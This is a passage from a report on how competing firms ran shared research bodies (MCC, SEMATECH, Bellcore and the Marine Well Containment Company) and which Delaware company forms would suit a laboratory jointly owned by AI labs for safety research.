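MCC had promised its owners leverage of five or ten to one, meaning that each dollar would buy access to five or ten dollars' worth of research because other firms were paying the rest. Werner wrote that many firms doubted they had even got their own dollar back. Ten firms that split a bill equally do each get access to ten dollars' worth of research for every dollar they pay, but the research is only worth that much to a firm that uses it.

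MCC's defenders replied that the owners had wasted good work. Their best evidence is the software Katherine Hammer developed at MCC for moving data between incompatible databases. None of the companies that had sponsored her wanted to bring it to market, and she left to found Evolutionary Technologies, which sold $3.5 million of software in its first full year and twice that in its second. Still, this was one of MCC's successes, and its sales were small compared with the tens of millions of dollars the owners had been spending every year.

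One owner, the computer company NCR, regularly sent scientists to Austin to look for technology it could use, and Texas Monthly counted it among the few happy exceptions. NCR was under the same rules as Honeywell, which suggests that a member's own effort made a large difference to what it got. That hardly excuses managers who couldn't say what they were going to deliver.

### The case for loose control

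Weisberg complained that nobody controlled the researchers. Cassiman (1998) argues in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability* that loose control was a large part of MCC's appeal, and that shared ownership made the loose control believable.

His argument starts from a hiring problem. Good researchers want to choose their own projects. A company can promise them that freedom, but they know that once they join, it will have a strong incentive to push them towards projects that make a quick profit. Many will therefore prefer a university.

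With several owners, interference becomes less likely. In Cassiman's model, owners can spend money finding out which project would pay best. If they succeed, the board overrules the researcher. If not, the researcher's choice stands. An owner who looks into the matter bears the whole cost of doing so, but with *n* equal owners it receives only 1/*n* of the benefit. Each owner therefore stops spending at the point where

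*P*′ × (1 − *α*) × *G* / *n* = *β*

Here *P*′ is the increase in the chance of identifying the best project from one more unit of inquiry, *G* is the value of that project, *α* is the chance that the researcher would have picked it anyway, and *β* is the cost of the extra unit. With twenty owners, no single owner will pay for an inquiry unless its value to the group is at least twenty times its cost. Owners therefore free-ride on each other's supervision and leave the researchers alone.

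MCC's staff turnover fits the theory. Under Inman, about 3% of researchers left each year, compared with about 10% at a typical American company. Of those who received an offer after visiting Austin, 90% accepted. Under his successor, Grant Dove, the owners handed control of MCC to the managers of their product divisions. These managers knew exactly what they wanted, which made the research easier to supervise, but they wanted it within one to three years. Turnover rose to 20%, then reached 30% in 1990, when Craig Fields arrived and began to treat each programme as a separate profit centre. By 1991, all nine of the original programme directors Cassiman lists had left.

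The numbers don't prove the theory, because money was also getting tighter in those years, and researchers leave when they expect their project to close. Cassiman himself says the case is too complex to show what the best design for MCC would have been. But the trade-off looks real. The freedom that brought good people to Austin also let them work for years on things no owner had asked for. Werner says the goals of many projects came more from researchers' interests than from the owners' most pressing problems.

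Some of this freedom is worth having for safety research. A lab's managers may not welcome a study that delays a profitable model, and it would be harder for twenty owners, or even six, to quietly stop the study than for one.

### MCC Ventures and the Staktek verdict

Fields came to MCC in July 1990 from the Defense Department's advanced research agency and became chief executive in March 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Craig Fields has been promoted to president* (1991). He thought the owners were ignoring MCC's technology because it reached them too early, as a prototype that still needed a lot of expensive work. Under his plan, the owners would get the first chance to pay for that work, and if they declined, outside investors could. This led to a series of spin-offs, new companies built on MCC's research.

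Dove had reluctantly allowed a few spin-offs. Fields encouraged them and gave MCC's staff shares in them. In September 1992 he set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to license and commercialise research, which the board approved unanimously. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* lists four spin-offs by 1994, including Hammer's company and Tamarack Storage Devices, which took over the holographic storage work.

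The benefits included getting otherwise unused research to customers and steadying staff turnover at about 17%. But researchers could now hope to own part of a start-up if their work left MCC, and would get nothing comparable if an owner adopted it. MCC's spokesman, Bill Stotesbery, said that Ventures had begun to affect the direction of some research projects. Russ McNaughton, 3M's director on the board, complained that Ventures was drawing good people away from the main work.

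MCC Ventures also looked for promising technology outside MCC. Its first find was RTB Technology, a small firm that claimed a new way of stacking chips to fit more into one package, and MCC signed a joint enterprise agreement with it in September 1992. The following year the head of a rival chip firm, Staktek, sued RTB and then MCC. He alleged that RTB's co-founder, his former business partner, was using secrets from when they worked together. In the summer of 1994 a jury agreed and awarded Staktek and its founder $26.75 million in damages against MCC.

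MCC was liable for RTB's actions because the two were in a joint enterprise, though nobody had accused MCC's own employees of direct involvement in misusing the secrets. The award was about two-thirds of MCC's annual revenue, and MCC's general counsel had warned during the trial that such a judgment would bankrupt the company. The parties later settled for an undisclosed sum.

Limited liability protected the owners, since the award was against MCC and not Boeing or Motorola. It would normally have protected MCC too if MCC had merely bought shares in RTB. A shared AI safety laboratory could make a similar mistake by going into business with a start-up that sells testing software, especially if the founders have recently left one of the labs.

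Fields had resigned in March 1994, before the verdict, and said he wanted to spend more time with his family. His successor, John McRary, closed MCC Ventures and promised to go back to collaborative research with many more assignees. MCC's board voted in June 2000 to dissolve the company, and the formal papers reportedly followed in 2004.

### How much the legal form explains

MCC's programmes had very different results, although they had the same charter and board and mostly the same owners. The packaging programme was the most productive. It improved modules that hold several chips and helped develop a faster way of attaching chips to flexible plastic. Barry Whalen, who ran it from 1984 to 1989, had spent twenty years in industry.

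In Stotesbery's own view, the chip-design programme came closest to outright failure. From 1985 to 1988 its researchers wrote about 70% of their programs in LISP, a language that many people then expected to dominate computing. None of the owners adopted LISP. Meanwhile, a new industry began selling design software on the open market, and MCC's tools became redundant. A nonprofit that relied on LISP would have had the same problems.

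The founders also misjudged the threat. They built MCC in response to a giant Japanese computer that never amounted to much, while the market was moving towards smaller machines. Many of the early owners made mainframes, the large central computers that smaller ones were replacing, and were laying off staff by the late 1980s. Gibson thought it was probably easier for them to cut back on MCC "than to lay off Joe down the hallway".

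The staffing problem doesn't seem to come from the corporate form either. SEMATECH, a nonprofit in the same city with several of the same members, borrowed most of its technical staff.

The funding rules did more of the damage. An owner under pressure could cut its subscriptions and keep its vote, so a few bad years for computer makers became a lasting loss for MCC. The owners had agreed these rules among themselves, and company law did not require them. They could instead have promised to fund each programme to its end, or tied votes to payments. A nonprofit that let its members subscribe to one project at a time would be just as exposed to such cuts.

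The for-profit form mattered most in the Fields years. Under that form, it was natural to judge research by its financial return, reward staff with shares, and treat start-ups as a source of income for the owners. A nonprofit's members, who have no claim on its profits, would have had less reason to push for this. Profit had never been the owners' main reason for joining. Werner said they had wanted research that would keep them competitive, and they could have had that from a company that never paid them royalties.

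## How did SEMATECH work as a nonprofit with government money?

SEMATECH was a nonprofit research corporation in Austin, Texas, that 14 American chip makers set up in 1987 to improve their manufacturing. Its members paid about $100 million a year and the Defense Department paid about the same, which gave it nearly three times MCC's peak income. Unlike MCC, it collected its dues reliably and borrowed good engineers from its members. But it dropped much of its original research plan within two years, lost three members in 1992 and spent heavily on a toolmaker that later closed.

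The founders were losing ground to Japan. American firms designed good chips, but Japanese factories made fewer faulty ones. The share of a factory's chips that work is called its yield. In 1986 American yields averaged 60% and Japanese yields 75%, according to figures in the General Accounting Office's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). The General Accounting Office (GAO) was Congress's auditor and reviewed SEMATECH's work every year.

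### Legal form and votes

The companies incorporated SEMATECH in Delaware in August 1987 as a not-for-profit research and development corporation, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). That description doesn't establish its federal tax status. SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for commercial sale, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that was looking for lessons for a new national chip research centre. The US government later put a nonprofit called Natcast in charge of that centre.

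Each member company had one seat on the board and one vote. The firms that supplied chip makers with machines and materials shared one vote through an association called SEMI/SEMATECH. The Defense Department's representative attended without a vote. Industry held all 15 votes, and there were no independent directors. The board set general policy and chose the chief executive. Senior technical staff from the members sat on a separate board that set research priorities, and 14 specialist boards reviewed the work about four times a year.

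A participation agreement required each member company to support SEMATECH at full funding for its first four years and to give two years' notice before leaving. A SEMATECH member, unlike an MCC owner, had to help pay for the whole budget or give up its membership.

### The dues formula

*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987) described the founders' plan while Congress was still considering it. Each chip maker would pay 1% of its semiconductor sales, including sales to its own divisions. No company would supply more than 15% of total funding, or about $37 million of the planned annual budget of about $250 million.

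The final cap was lower. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, give it as 15% of the members' half of the budget, or $15 million, with a minimum payment of $1 million. This agrees with GAO, which found that dues generally ran from $1 million to $15 million. A company that mainly bought chips for its own electronic products could pay on the value of its purchases. In millions of dollars, with *S* for a company's yearly semiconductor sales, the rule was:

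dues = 1% of *S*, but never less than 1 or more than 15

The minimum therefore applied to companies with sales below $100 million, and the cap to those with sales above $1.5 billion.

| Semiconductor sales | Dues | Share of sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

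The formula treated medium-sized companies alike but burdened the smallest most. One company could pay fifteen times as much as another for the same single vote. SEMATECH defended equal votes as a way to stop the largest members from dominating the rest. The $15 million cap on payments made this easier for those members to accept.

Late joiners owed dues for every year since SEMATECH began. The founders wanted to stop companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded before they paid anything. A small firm that joined in the fifth year would have owed at least $5 million, and no new American company joined in those years. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop the rule, but it hadn't changed the agreement because nobody was seriously applying.

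GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) surveyed executives at ten chip makers about why they had not joined the consortium. Most said they were too small to afford the minimum dues of $1 million a year. They had gained little or nothing directly from SEMATECH's research, though five of the ten thought it was improving the industry's position to at least a moderate extent. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership for such firms, with access to papers and workshops. AI labs could base dues on a percentage of revenue, as SEMATECH did with chip sales, but a high minimum would shut out smaller labs.

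### The federal half

Congress authorised grants to SEMATECH in December 1987. The Defense Secretary handed supervision to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which signed an agreement with SEMATECH the following May. The money came with several conditions:

- Federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half the cost of the research in any year.
- Before each payment, SEMATECH's outside accountant had to certify how much the members had put in.
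- SEMATECH had to write an annual operating plan in consultation with the Defense Department.
- An independent accountant had to audit its use of federal money, and GAO then commented on the audit.

These conditions gave the members another reason to pay on time, because a missing dollar of dues could cost SEMATECH a dollar of federal money as well. GAO's cumulative totals give the following yearly payments:

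| Year | Members | DARPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | $78.4 million | $77.0 million |
| 1989 | $104.7 million | $104.7 million |
| 1990 | $107.4 million | $84.0 million |
| 1991 | $102.5 million | $104.6 million |

DARPA still owed $23.4 million at the end of 1990, which explains that year's lower figure. The state of Texas also provided a site and buildings through the University of Texas. After adding a yearly value for those buildings and the interest on members' money, GAO found that the private side was ahead by only $4.6 million out of more than $800 million.

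The real public share was slightly higher than these accounts show. Five of the 13 members that answered GAO had included some of their SEMATECH costs in the overheads they charged on other federal contracts. GAO's *Assessment of the Financial Audit for SEMATECH's Activities in 1989* (1991) had already suggested that Congress allow for this when it set the grant. The three companies that gave figures had charged a total of about $3.7 million over several years, so the effect was probably small.

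Before signing, DARPA made SEMATECH promise clearer milestones and commit 20% of its budget to projects outside its own facilities. After that, supervision was fairly light. DARPA gave grants, which don't bind a researcher to a fixed list of results as a procurement contract does, so SEMATECH could change its plans without renegotiating. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had neither micromanaged the work nor pushed it towards weapons. He had reason to speak well of an agency that paid half his budget, but SEMATECH's later history supports his account.

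The public advisory body worked much less well. Congress had created a council of five officials and seven people from outside government to advise on SEMATECH's goals and report on its progress. Almost two years later the council had never met, because the Defense Secretary hadn't sent the President the seven names. An official at the Commerce Department wrote its first annual report anyway. Congress later provided for a 16-member Semiconductor Technology Council with a quorum of eleven (*15 USC 4603*). Only six members are officials who sit automatically, so a president could stall this council too by making no appointments.

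Clark McFadden, the lawyer who introduced a later review of SEMATECH's history, thought it probably wouldn't have formed without federal money. He believed government involvement created urgency and made companies feel they couldn't risk being left out (National Research Council, *The U.S. Experience*, 2003).

### Engineers on loan

SEMATECH planned from the start to borrow at least half of its technical staff from its member companies as assignees, whereas MCC had hired most of its researchers from outside its membership. By March 1991, 212 of SEMATECH's 335 professional and technical employees, or 63%, were assignees, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) and the National Academies. Each company had sent between two and 38 people, and most stayed for about two years.

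The rules reduced what a member company gave up by sending a good employee. SEMATECH reimbursed the member for the assignee's salary and would not hire an assignee permanently unless the member agreed. Companies that paid higher dues could generally send more people. SEMATECH looked for engineers with five to ten years of relevant experience who ranked in the top 10–15% of their field, and its own managers interviewed candidates. One member screened seven volunteers for every one it put forward.

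Some evidence suggests that the assignees from member companies were of high quality. In 1991, five of seven senior executives from those companies rated the assignees as high or very high quality, and the other two said the same of the people their own companies had sent. The executives had chosen many of these people, so their ratings are weak evidence on their own. GAO also took a random sample of 20 assignees' files from 1989. Ten assignees had received at least one "outstanding" rating from a SEMATECH interviewer, six had been rated no better than acceptable, and four had no rating on file. Most of the six had arrived when SEMATECH was hiring quickly.

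Assignees also need a good job to go back to. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 who returned to their companies between June 1990 and May 1991. Almost all said they would have gone again, and 13 said the assignment was valuable for their careers. If an AI lab lent a researcher to a shared body and then gave her best projects to someone else, its other researchers would soon stop volunteering.

Borrowed staff also caused trouble, because many had little experience of budgets and some brought pet projects from their own companies that were unrelated to SEMATECH's strategy. SEMATECH set up an investment council to stop managers from competing to steer contracts towards their favourite areas.

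The type of work probably helped as much as the rules. A factory engineer could use what she had learned about a machine as soon as she returned to her company, while MCC's research was often years from any product. Robert Noyce, the Intel co-founder who was SEMATECH's first permanent chief executive, and his successor, William Spencer, also pressed the members to send their best people.

### From making chips to improving tools

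SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It would build a complete chip factory, develop better manufacturing methods there, and teach them to the members. Builders finished the factory in 32 weeks, although similar plants usually took about two years. To get production started, AT&T and IBM each contributed the technology for one of their memory chips.

Rivalry between the members soon hindered the plan. AT&T regarded its process as proprietary, so SEMATECH could not pass the details to the others. After SEMATECH had shown that it could make the chip, it had little reason to make the chip better. The companies also wanted different things. Gordon Moore, another of Intel's founders, recalled that some members expected the next generation of technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on production lines in its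 early years but achieved little with them. Moore also blamed a lack of full-time leadership at the start.

Meanwhile, American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment were in danger. By 1989 Japanese companies held four of the top five places among equipment suppliers, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). In a study that year, SEMATECH found that its members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers.

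SEMATECH therefore shifted money to the suppliers, paying them to improve existing machines or develop new ones. It tested the results in its factory and on members' production lines. By 1991, about 48% of the budget supported outside research. The factory was running at about 60% of capacity in 1992, and GAO thought SEMATECH could have built a cheaper one if it had studied the suppliers' problems first.

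This work suited rivals better because chip makers compete on their manufacturing processes but buy many of their machines from the same suppliers, and all lose when a machine keeps breaking down. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because each customer wanted something different. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests by priority, made the first ten the standard, and cut nine months from the development time. SEMATECH also wrote a common method for calculating what a machine would cost over its life, including the chips it spoiled. At least eight of the 13 members that answered GAO's survey adopted it.

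AI labs have a similar choice. They are unlikely to share the details of how they train their best models, but they could develop testing software together and require outside evaluators to use it.

The labs could also borrow a SEMATECH practice called blind benchmarking. Members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each received the full set with the company names removed. A company could find its own figures and see how far behind it was, and one discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other member. With only three or four labs, though, they would probably guess whose numbers were whose.

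SEMATECH's largest supplier project went badly. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, took $108 million of the $287 million that SEMATECH spent on outside research contracts between 1988 and 1992. Much of the effort went into GCA, an American maker that had lost most of its market to Japan. In 1991, executives at some member companies thought the project had given GCA some chance of recovery, where before it had none. A year later, the computer company Digital Equipment planned to use GCA's machines in a new factory. But GCA closed after SEMATECH had invested $75 million in it, according to CSIS. Critics said SEMATECH was too concerned with saving American companies in a global industry.

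### Who could use the results, and who left

Helping suppliers also made it easier to free-ride, because chip makers that paid no dues could buy the improved machines too. At first, SEMATECH's contracts gave members the exclusive right to buy new equipment for a year. But the suppliers needed customers worldwide to survive, so in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive the equipment first. Once a machine was ready for market, the supplier could sell it to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors.

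AI labs that wanted their safety methods to spread would still have to decide what members would get for their dues that nonmembers wouldn't, such as earlier access to results or a say in what to study next.

LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Flamm and Wang count a third departure that year. Micron had only recently announced its plans to leave when GAO reported in July, and GAO listed it as gone by September. Either SEMATECH didn't insist on the full two years' notice, or GAO counted companies as gone from the date they gave notice.

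LSI Logic and Harris, which was still a member that summer, had joined for better manufacturing methods. Both told GAO that they hadn't received the return they expected, because they were less interested in developing the next generation of machines. The National Academies suggested that the new agenda may have reflected the concerns of the largest members, who most wanted a reliable American supply of tools. If so, giving each company one vote did not protect the smaller members from a change of purpose. They could only leave or keep paying for research they no longer wanted.

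### Did the members get their money's worth?

GAO asked the original members in 1992 what they had gained for their money:

| Answer | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Breaking even or better overall | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
| Breaking even or better for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Less than expected | Harris, LSI Logic |
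| No overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |
| No reply | Micron |

This is a much better result than MCC's, but the companies were judging their own decision to join, and most wanted federal funding to continue. NCR gave one of the more concrete answers, saying that SEMATECH's work had brought new technology into its factories 9 to 12 months earlier.

Link, Teece and Finan asked SEMATECH's members what a sample of projects finished by April 1993 had been worth to them. From the answers they calculated an internal rate of return, which is the yearly interest rate at which a project's benefits would equal its costs. Flamm and Wang point out that the companies hadn't tracked these benefits consistently, so the answers were partly guesswork. Where a company wouldn't guess, Link, Teece and Finan entered zero, which probably made the estimated return too low. Their sample also left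 out projects that SEMATECH abandoned, which may have made it too high. They did not try to measure benefits to the rest of society, so their study can't show whether the federal grant was a good use of public money.

John Horrigan studied how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical advances. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Horrigan also found some evidence that companies outside SEMATECH gained, which is consistent with its results spreading beyond those who had paid for them.

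The industry recovered. By 1991 American yields had risen to 84%, against 93% in Japan, narrowing the gap from 15 points to nine. But AT&T warned that American chip makers usually held their market share in recessions and lost it in the recovery. GAO concluded that SEMATECH's role in halting the decline wasn't clear.

### The studies of research spending

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D Subsidies*, examined whether SEMATECH changed how much its members spent on research. They used data on 71 firms from 1971 to 1993, six of them SEMATECH members. Leaving out their adjustment for a firm's age, the equation was:

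*R*(*i*, *t*) = *c*(*i*) + *c*(*t*) + *ρ* × *R*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *s* × *M*(*i*, *t*)

*R* is firm *i*'s research spending in year *t* as a percentage of its sales. *c*(*i*) accounts for lasting differences between firms, and *c*(*t*) accounts for events that affected the whole industry in a given year. *ρ* measures how far a firm's spending carries over from the previous year. *M* is 1 when the firm is a SEMATECH member and 0 when it isn't, so *s* is the estimated effect of membership in percentage points of sales.

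Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH members spent less on research than they otherwise would have. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the data, reran the analysis, and found that the original article had swapped two sets of results. The estimated reduction in spending almost disappeared when they weighted all firms equally, but remained when they gave larger firms more weight.

The comparison group was weak too. All six members in the sample were large chip makers with many products, but only five of the other firms were, and 12 didn't make or design chips at all. Flamm and Wang tried more suitable comparison groups, then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998.

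| Estimate | Effect of membership (points of sales) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irwin and Klenow as published, equal weights | −1.04 | 0.56 |
| Irwin and Klenow as published, larger firms weighted more | −1.53 | 0.45 |
| Same data re-run, equal weights | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Same data re-run, larger firms weighted more | −1.53 | 0.52 |
| Large, varied chip makers only, weighted | −1.29 | 1.14 |
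| Large and specialised chip makers, weighted | −1.52 | 0.55 |
| Those two groups with more firms, to 1998, weighted | −2.25 | 0.69 |
| Those two groups with more firms, to 1998, year-to-year changes, weighted | −0.71 | 1.23 |

As a rough guide, an estimate should be at least about twice its standard error to be credible. Several rows pass this test and several fail. The long-run effect is *s* / (1 − *ρ*), which is larger than *s* because a cut in one year carries over into the next. For the large and specialised chip makers in the original data, *ρ* was 0.34, so the long-run effect was −1.52 / 0.66, or about −2.3 percentage points. Chip makers typically spent about 10% of sales on research, so this would cut their research spending by nearly a quarter.

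Flamm and Wang cautiously concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They had little confidence in the size of the effect, because it changed so much with the choice of firms, years and method.

### Less duplication or less effort

Suppose 14 companies each spend $1 million testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $1 million and gives them all the results, total spending falls by $13 million and no knowledge is lost. Suppose instead that each company cancels a different $1 million project because it expects SEMATECH to cover the subject, and SEMATECH never does. The companies' accounts would show a similar saving, even though nobody did the research.

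Irwin and Klenow favoured the first explanation, that SEMATECH mainly saved its members from repeating each other's work, and argued that companies would do this for their own benefit without a subsidy. Flamm and Wang replied that this can't be concluded from the spending figures. Companies that plan their research together may rationally spend less when little of that research would leak to rivals. Even if the whole saving came from less duplication, further research could be worth more to society than to the companies paying for it, which is the usual argument for a subsidy.

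Shared research can also make members spend more. Two companies might each have a promising product that isn't worth pursuing because the groundwork costs too much. If they split the groundwork, both products may become worth developing. Membership therefore affects spending in several ways, some of which cancel out.

Companies counted their SEMATECH dues as part of their own research spending, so their accounts can understate cuts to their other research. If a member paid the full 1% of sales in dues and its total research spending fell by 1.5 percentage points of sales, it had cut its other research by 2.5 points.

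If AI labs set up a shared body and their own safety spending then fell, it would be similarly unclear whether they had stopped repeating each other's tests or had simply stopped testing. Finding out would require a list of the work each lab was doing before the body was set up.

In the economic models that Flamm and Wang review, a joint research venture produces the most useful research when the companies agree together how much to spend and commit themselves to it. It produces the least when each company decides separately, because each hopes the others will pay. MCC's optional subscriptions were closer to separate decisions. SEMATECH's formula, four-year commitment and notice period were closer to a joint commitment, and its members' payments held steady. The models leave out much of the real SEMATECH, including the subsidy and the companies that never joined, but the two cases are consistent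 with their prediction.

### After the federal money

The government originally expected to pay for five years. In 1992 DARPA proposed to give SEMATECH $80 million for one more year and then make it compete with universities and individual companies for project money. SEMATECH's managers objected that this would shift their work from technology members could use in two or three years to research that might take more than ten. Ten of the 12 remaining members said or implied they would not pay more to replace lost government money. Texas Instruments and AT&T said any extra money would have to come out of their own research.

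Congress continued the funding for several more years, and the federal total came to about $850 million. Then the companies decided not to ask for more, which Moore said surprised people in Washington. Flamm and Wang say the funding ended in the 1996 fiscal year, while the National Research Council says it fell to zero in 1997.

SEMATECH's members kept paying after federal matching funds ended, and they paid more than before. For Flamm and Wang, the one certain thing about SEMATECH is that these companies found it worth their money even without federal funds to match. Their continued payments are stronger evidence of its value than any of the surveys, although the companies most disappointed with SEMATECH had already left.

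SEMATECH at first admitted only American companies, and in 1988 it turned away the Japanese company NEC, even though NEC had a factory in the United States. By the mid-1990s the industry was preparing to move to larger, 300 mm wafers, and suppliers couldn't afford to build different machines for each country. In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign chip makers on that project.

In 1998 SEMATECH created a subsidiary, International SEMATECH, for work it wanted to share more widely. Dunn (1998) reported in *Globalization to be reality at SEMATECH* that Hyundai, Philips, SGS-Thomson, Siemens and Taiwan's TSMC joined the ten American members. The subsidiary had its own board and about 150 staff, while the parent kept about 520. Their combined budget rose from $125 million to $160 million, split roughly equally. Most American members were expected to send the same person to both boards, so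 SEMATECH planned to hold the meetings back to back.

The subsidiary let the American members open some projects to foreign companies without giving them a vote on everything else. AI labs could use the same structure to include a foreign lab in testing while keeping it out of more sensitive research. SEMATECH's division lasted only until 1999, when the parent reorganised as International SEMATECH, which had eight American and five foreign members by 2003. It later moved from Austin to Albany, New York, where the state's nanotechnology college eventually absorbed it.

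## How would AI labs set up a jointly owned subsidiary today?

Labs that wanted a jointly owned research company would probably form it in Delaware, where SEMATECH and the Frontier Model Forum incorporated. Filing the papers takes about a day, but negotiating the agreement between the owners takes longer. They have to agree on who supplies what, who gets the results and who decides when they disagree. The kind of company they choose determines how much of this they can settle for themselves.

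### Corporation, public benefit corporation or LLC

The directors of an ordinary stock corporation owe a duty of care, which requires them to make informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company and its stockholders ahead of themselves. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) describes their traditional aim as maximising value for stockholders. A safety laboratory may have other aims. For example, its researchers might find a good way to detect deception in models, and a software firm might offer $200 million for exclusive rights. If every owner would rather give the method away, nobody will sue the directors for doing that. But if one owner needs the money, it can argue that the board should not have given away the company's most valuable asset.

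A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company with shares, but its charter must name a public benefit, such as reducing severe risks from AI. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this form for their own businesses, so their lawyers know it well.

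When directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation, they must normally seek the best price reasonably available, a rule lawyers call *Revlon* after a 1986 case. In July 2026, a Delaware judge held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that this rule doesn't apply to a public benefit corporation, because its directors have to weigh more than price, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The board of a shared laboratory could therefore probably accept a lower bid from a buyer that promised to keep publishing. The ruling was the first on this point, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that there is still little case law on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations.

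Outsiders can do little to enforce the public benefit. The directors owe no duty to the people it is meant to help, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors balance it against other interests. Six equal owners would each hold almost 17%, so any of them could sue, but a university or an injured user could not. The board must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to the stockholders. Labs that wanted public trust could use the charter to make the report public and require outside certification. They could not merge the Forum into the new company, because Delaware bars mergers between public benefit corporations and nonprofits without stock.

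An LLC gives its owners far more freedom. Section 18-1101 of Delaware's LLC Act (FindLaw's text) lets the owners' agreement expand, restrict or eliminate owners' and managers' duties. The agreement can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a narrow duty that courts use to fill gaps in a contract. Owners who want to eliminate the duty of loyalty must use "plain and unambiguous" wording, according to Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*.

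Delaware judges hold LLC owners to the agreements they signed. In a recent case, minority owners of the clinic chain CityMD objected to a merger that paid them only if they gave up some of their contractual protections. According to Nossaman's *Lessons in LLC Governance*, the court found that the LLC agreement allowed this and refused to use the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing to replace duties the agreement had removed. A small lab joining an LLC whose agreement was drafted by a much larger rival's lawyers would need to read the whole agreement carefully.

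| | Stock corporation | Public benefit corporation | LLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes duties to whom | Directors, to the company and its stockholders | The same, but directors must also weigh the public benefit and the people affected | Managers, to the company and its owners, unless the agreement says otherwise |
| What the owners can waive | Damages for directors' carelessness; the company's claim to specified business opportunities | The same | Any of these duties, but not the implied covenant |
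| What happens to surplus | The board decides whether to pay dividends | The same | Whatever the agreement says, including a ban on paying it out |

For a laboratory with a few well-advised owners, the LLC is probably the best of the three. Delaware lets an LLC pursue any lawful purpose, whether or not for profit, so the LLC agreement can commit all surplus to research. This commitment is weaker than a nonprofit's, because the owners can later amend the agreement and share out the money.

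### Bellcore

Bell Communications Research, known as Bellcore, began in October 1983 as part of the break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly, and the seven resulting regional telephone companies owned it equally, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 97-06-086* (1997). By 1995 it had 6,000 employees and an annual budget of $1 billion, about fourteen times MCC's peak income. Andrews called it a nonprofit institution in *Psst! Want to Buy a Research Lab?*, but a later filing by its buyer, SAIC, describes a Delaware corporation with common stock. Bellcore seems to have been an ordinary company that its owners chose to run without profits.

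Bellcore's board had ten members in 1994, one executive from each of the seven owners and three from Bellcore itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Bells May Spin Off Research Unit* (1994). The owners held equal shares but paid project by project, so their payments roughly followed use. Brosch (1992), in *Direct Testimony of Michael L. Brosch*, examined the bills on behalf of Florida's telephone customers and counted 702 projects that BellSouth's subsidiary Southern Bell had helped fund the year before. Each project had its own budget, clients and promised results, and the owners took part at varying levels. An audit by the Florida Public Service Commission put BellSouth's share of certain costs at 16.3%, although it held a seventh of the stock (14.3%).

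The telephone companies could afford this partly because, as regulated monopolies, they could recover most of the cost through customers' bills. Brosch asked regulators to disallow only 28 of the 702 projects for the time being, mostly research on future networks that might never benefit ordinary telephone users. AI labs would have to pay for a shared laboratory with money they could otherwise spend on competing.

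Bellcore's owners began to see each other as competitors within a few years. US West gave notice that it would leave when its funding commitment ran out in 1990. According to the company history *Telcordia Technologies, Inc*, it stayed after the board changed the rules to let owners keep their privately commissioned work confidential for two years. In 1993 US West paid $2.5 billion for a stake in Time Warner's entertainment business, which ran cable television in the home territory of another owner, Nynex. The rivalry made the companies less willing to use Bellcore, as Hoke reported in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*.

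In November 1996 the board agreed to sell Bellcore to SAIC, an engineering firm, for $646 million, split equally among its owners. California's regulators approved the sale "somewhat sentimentally" and said joint ownership might soon have become anti-competitive. Bellcore had worked for years because its owners started out with similar needs and separate territories, whereas AI labs would be direct competitors from the start.

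### The Marine Well Containment Company

In April 2010 a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and leaked oil for 87 days. On 21 July, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell announced that they would commit $1 billion to equipment for capping or containing future blowouts (Chevron, *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*, 2010). Each put in $250 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Major Oil Companies Join Together to Create "Marine Well Containment Company"* (2011).

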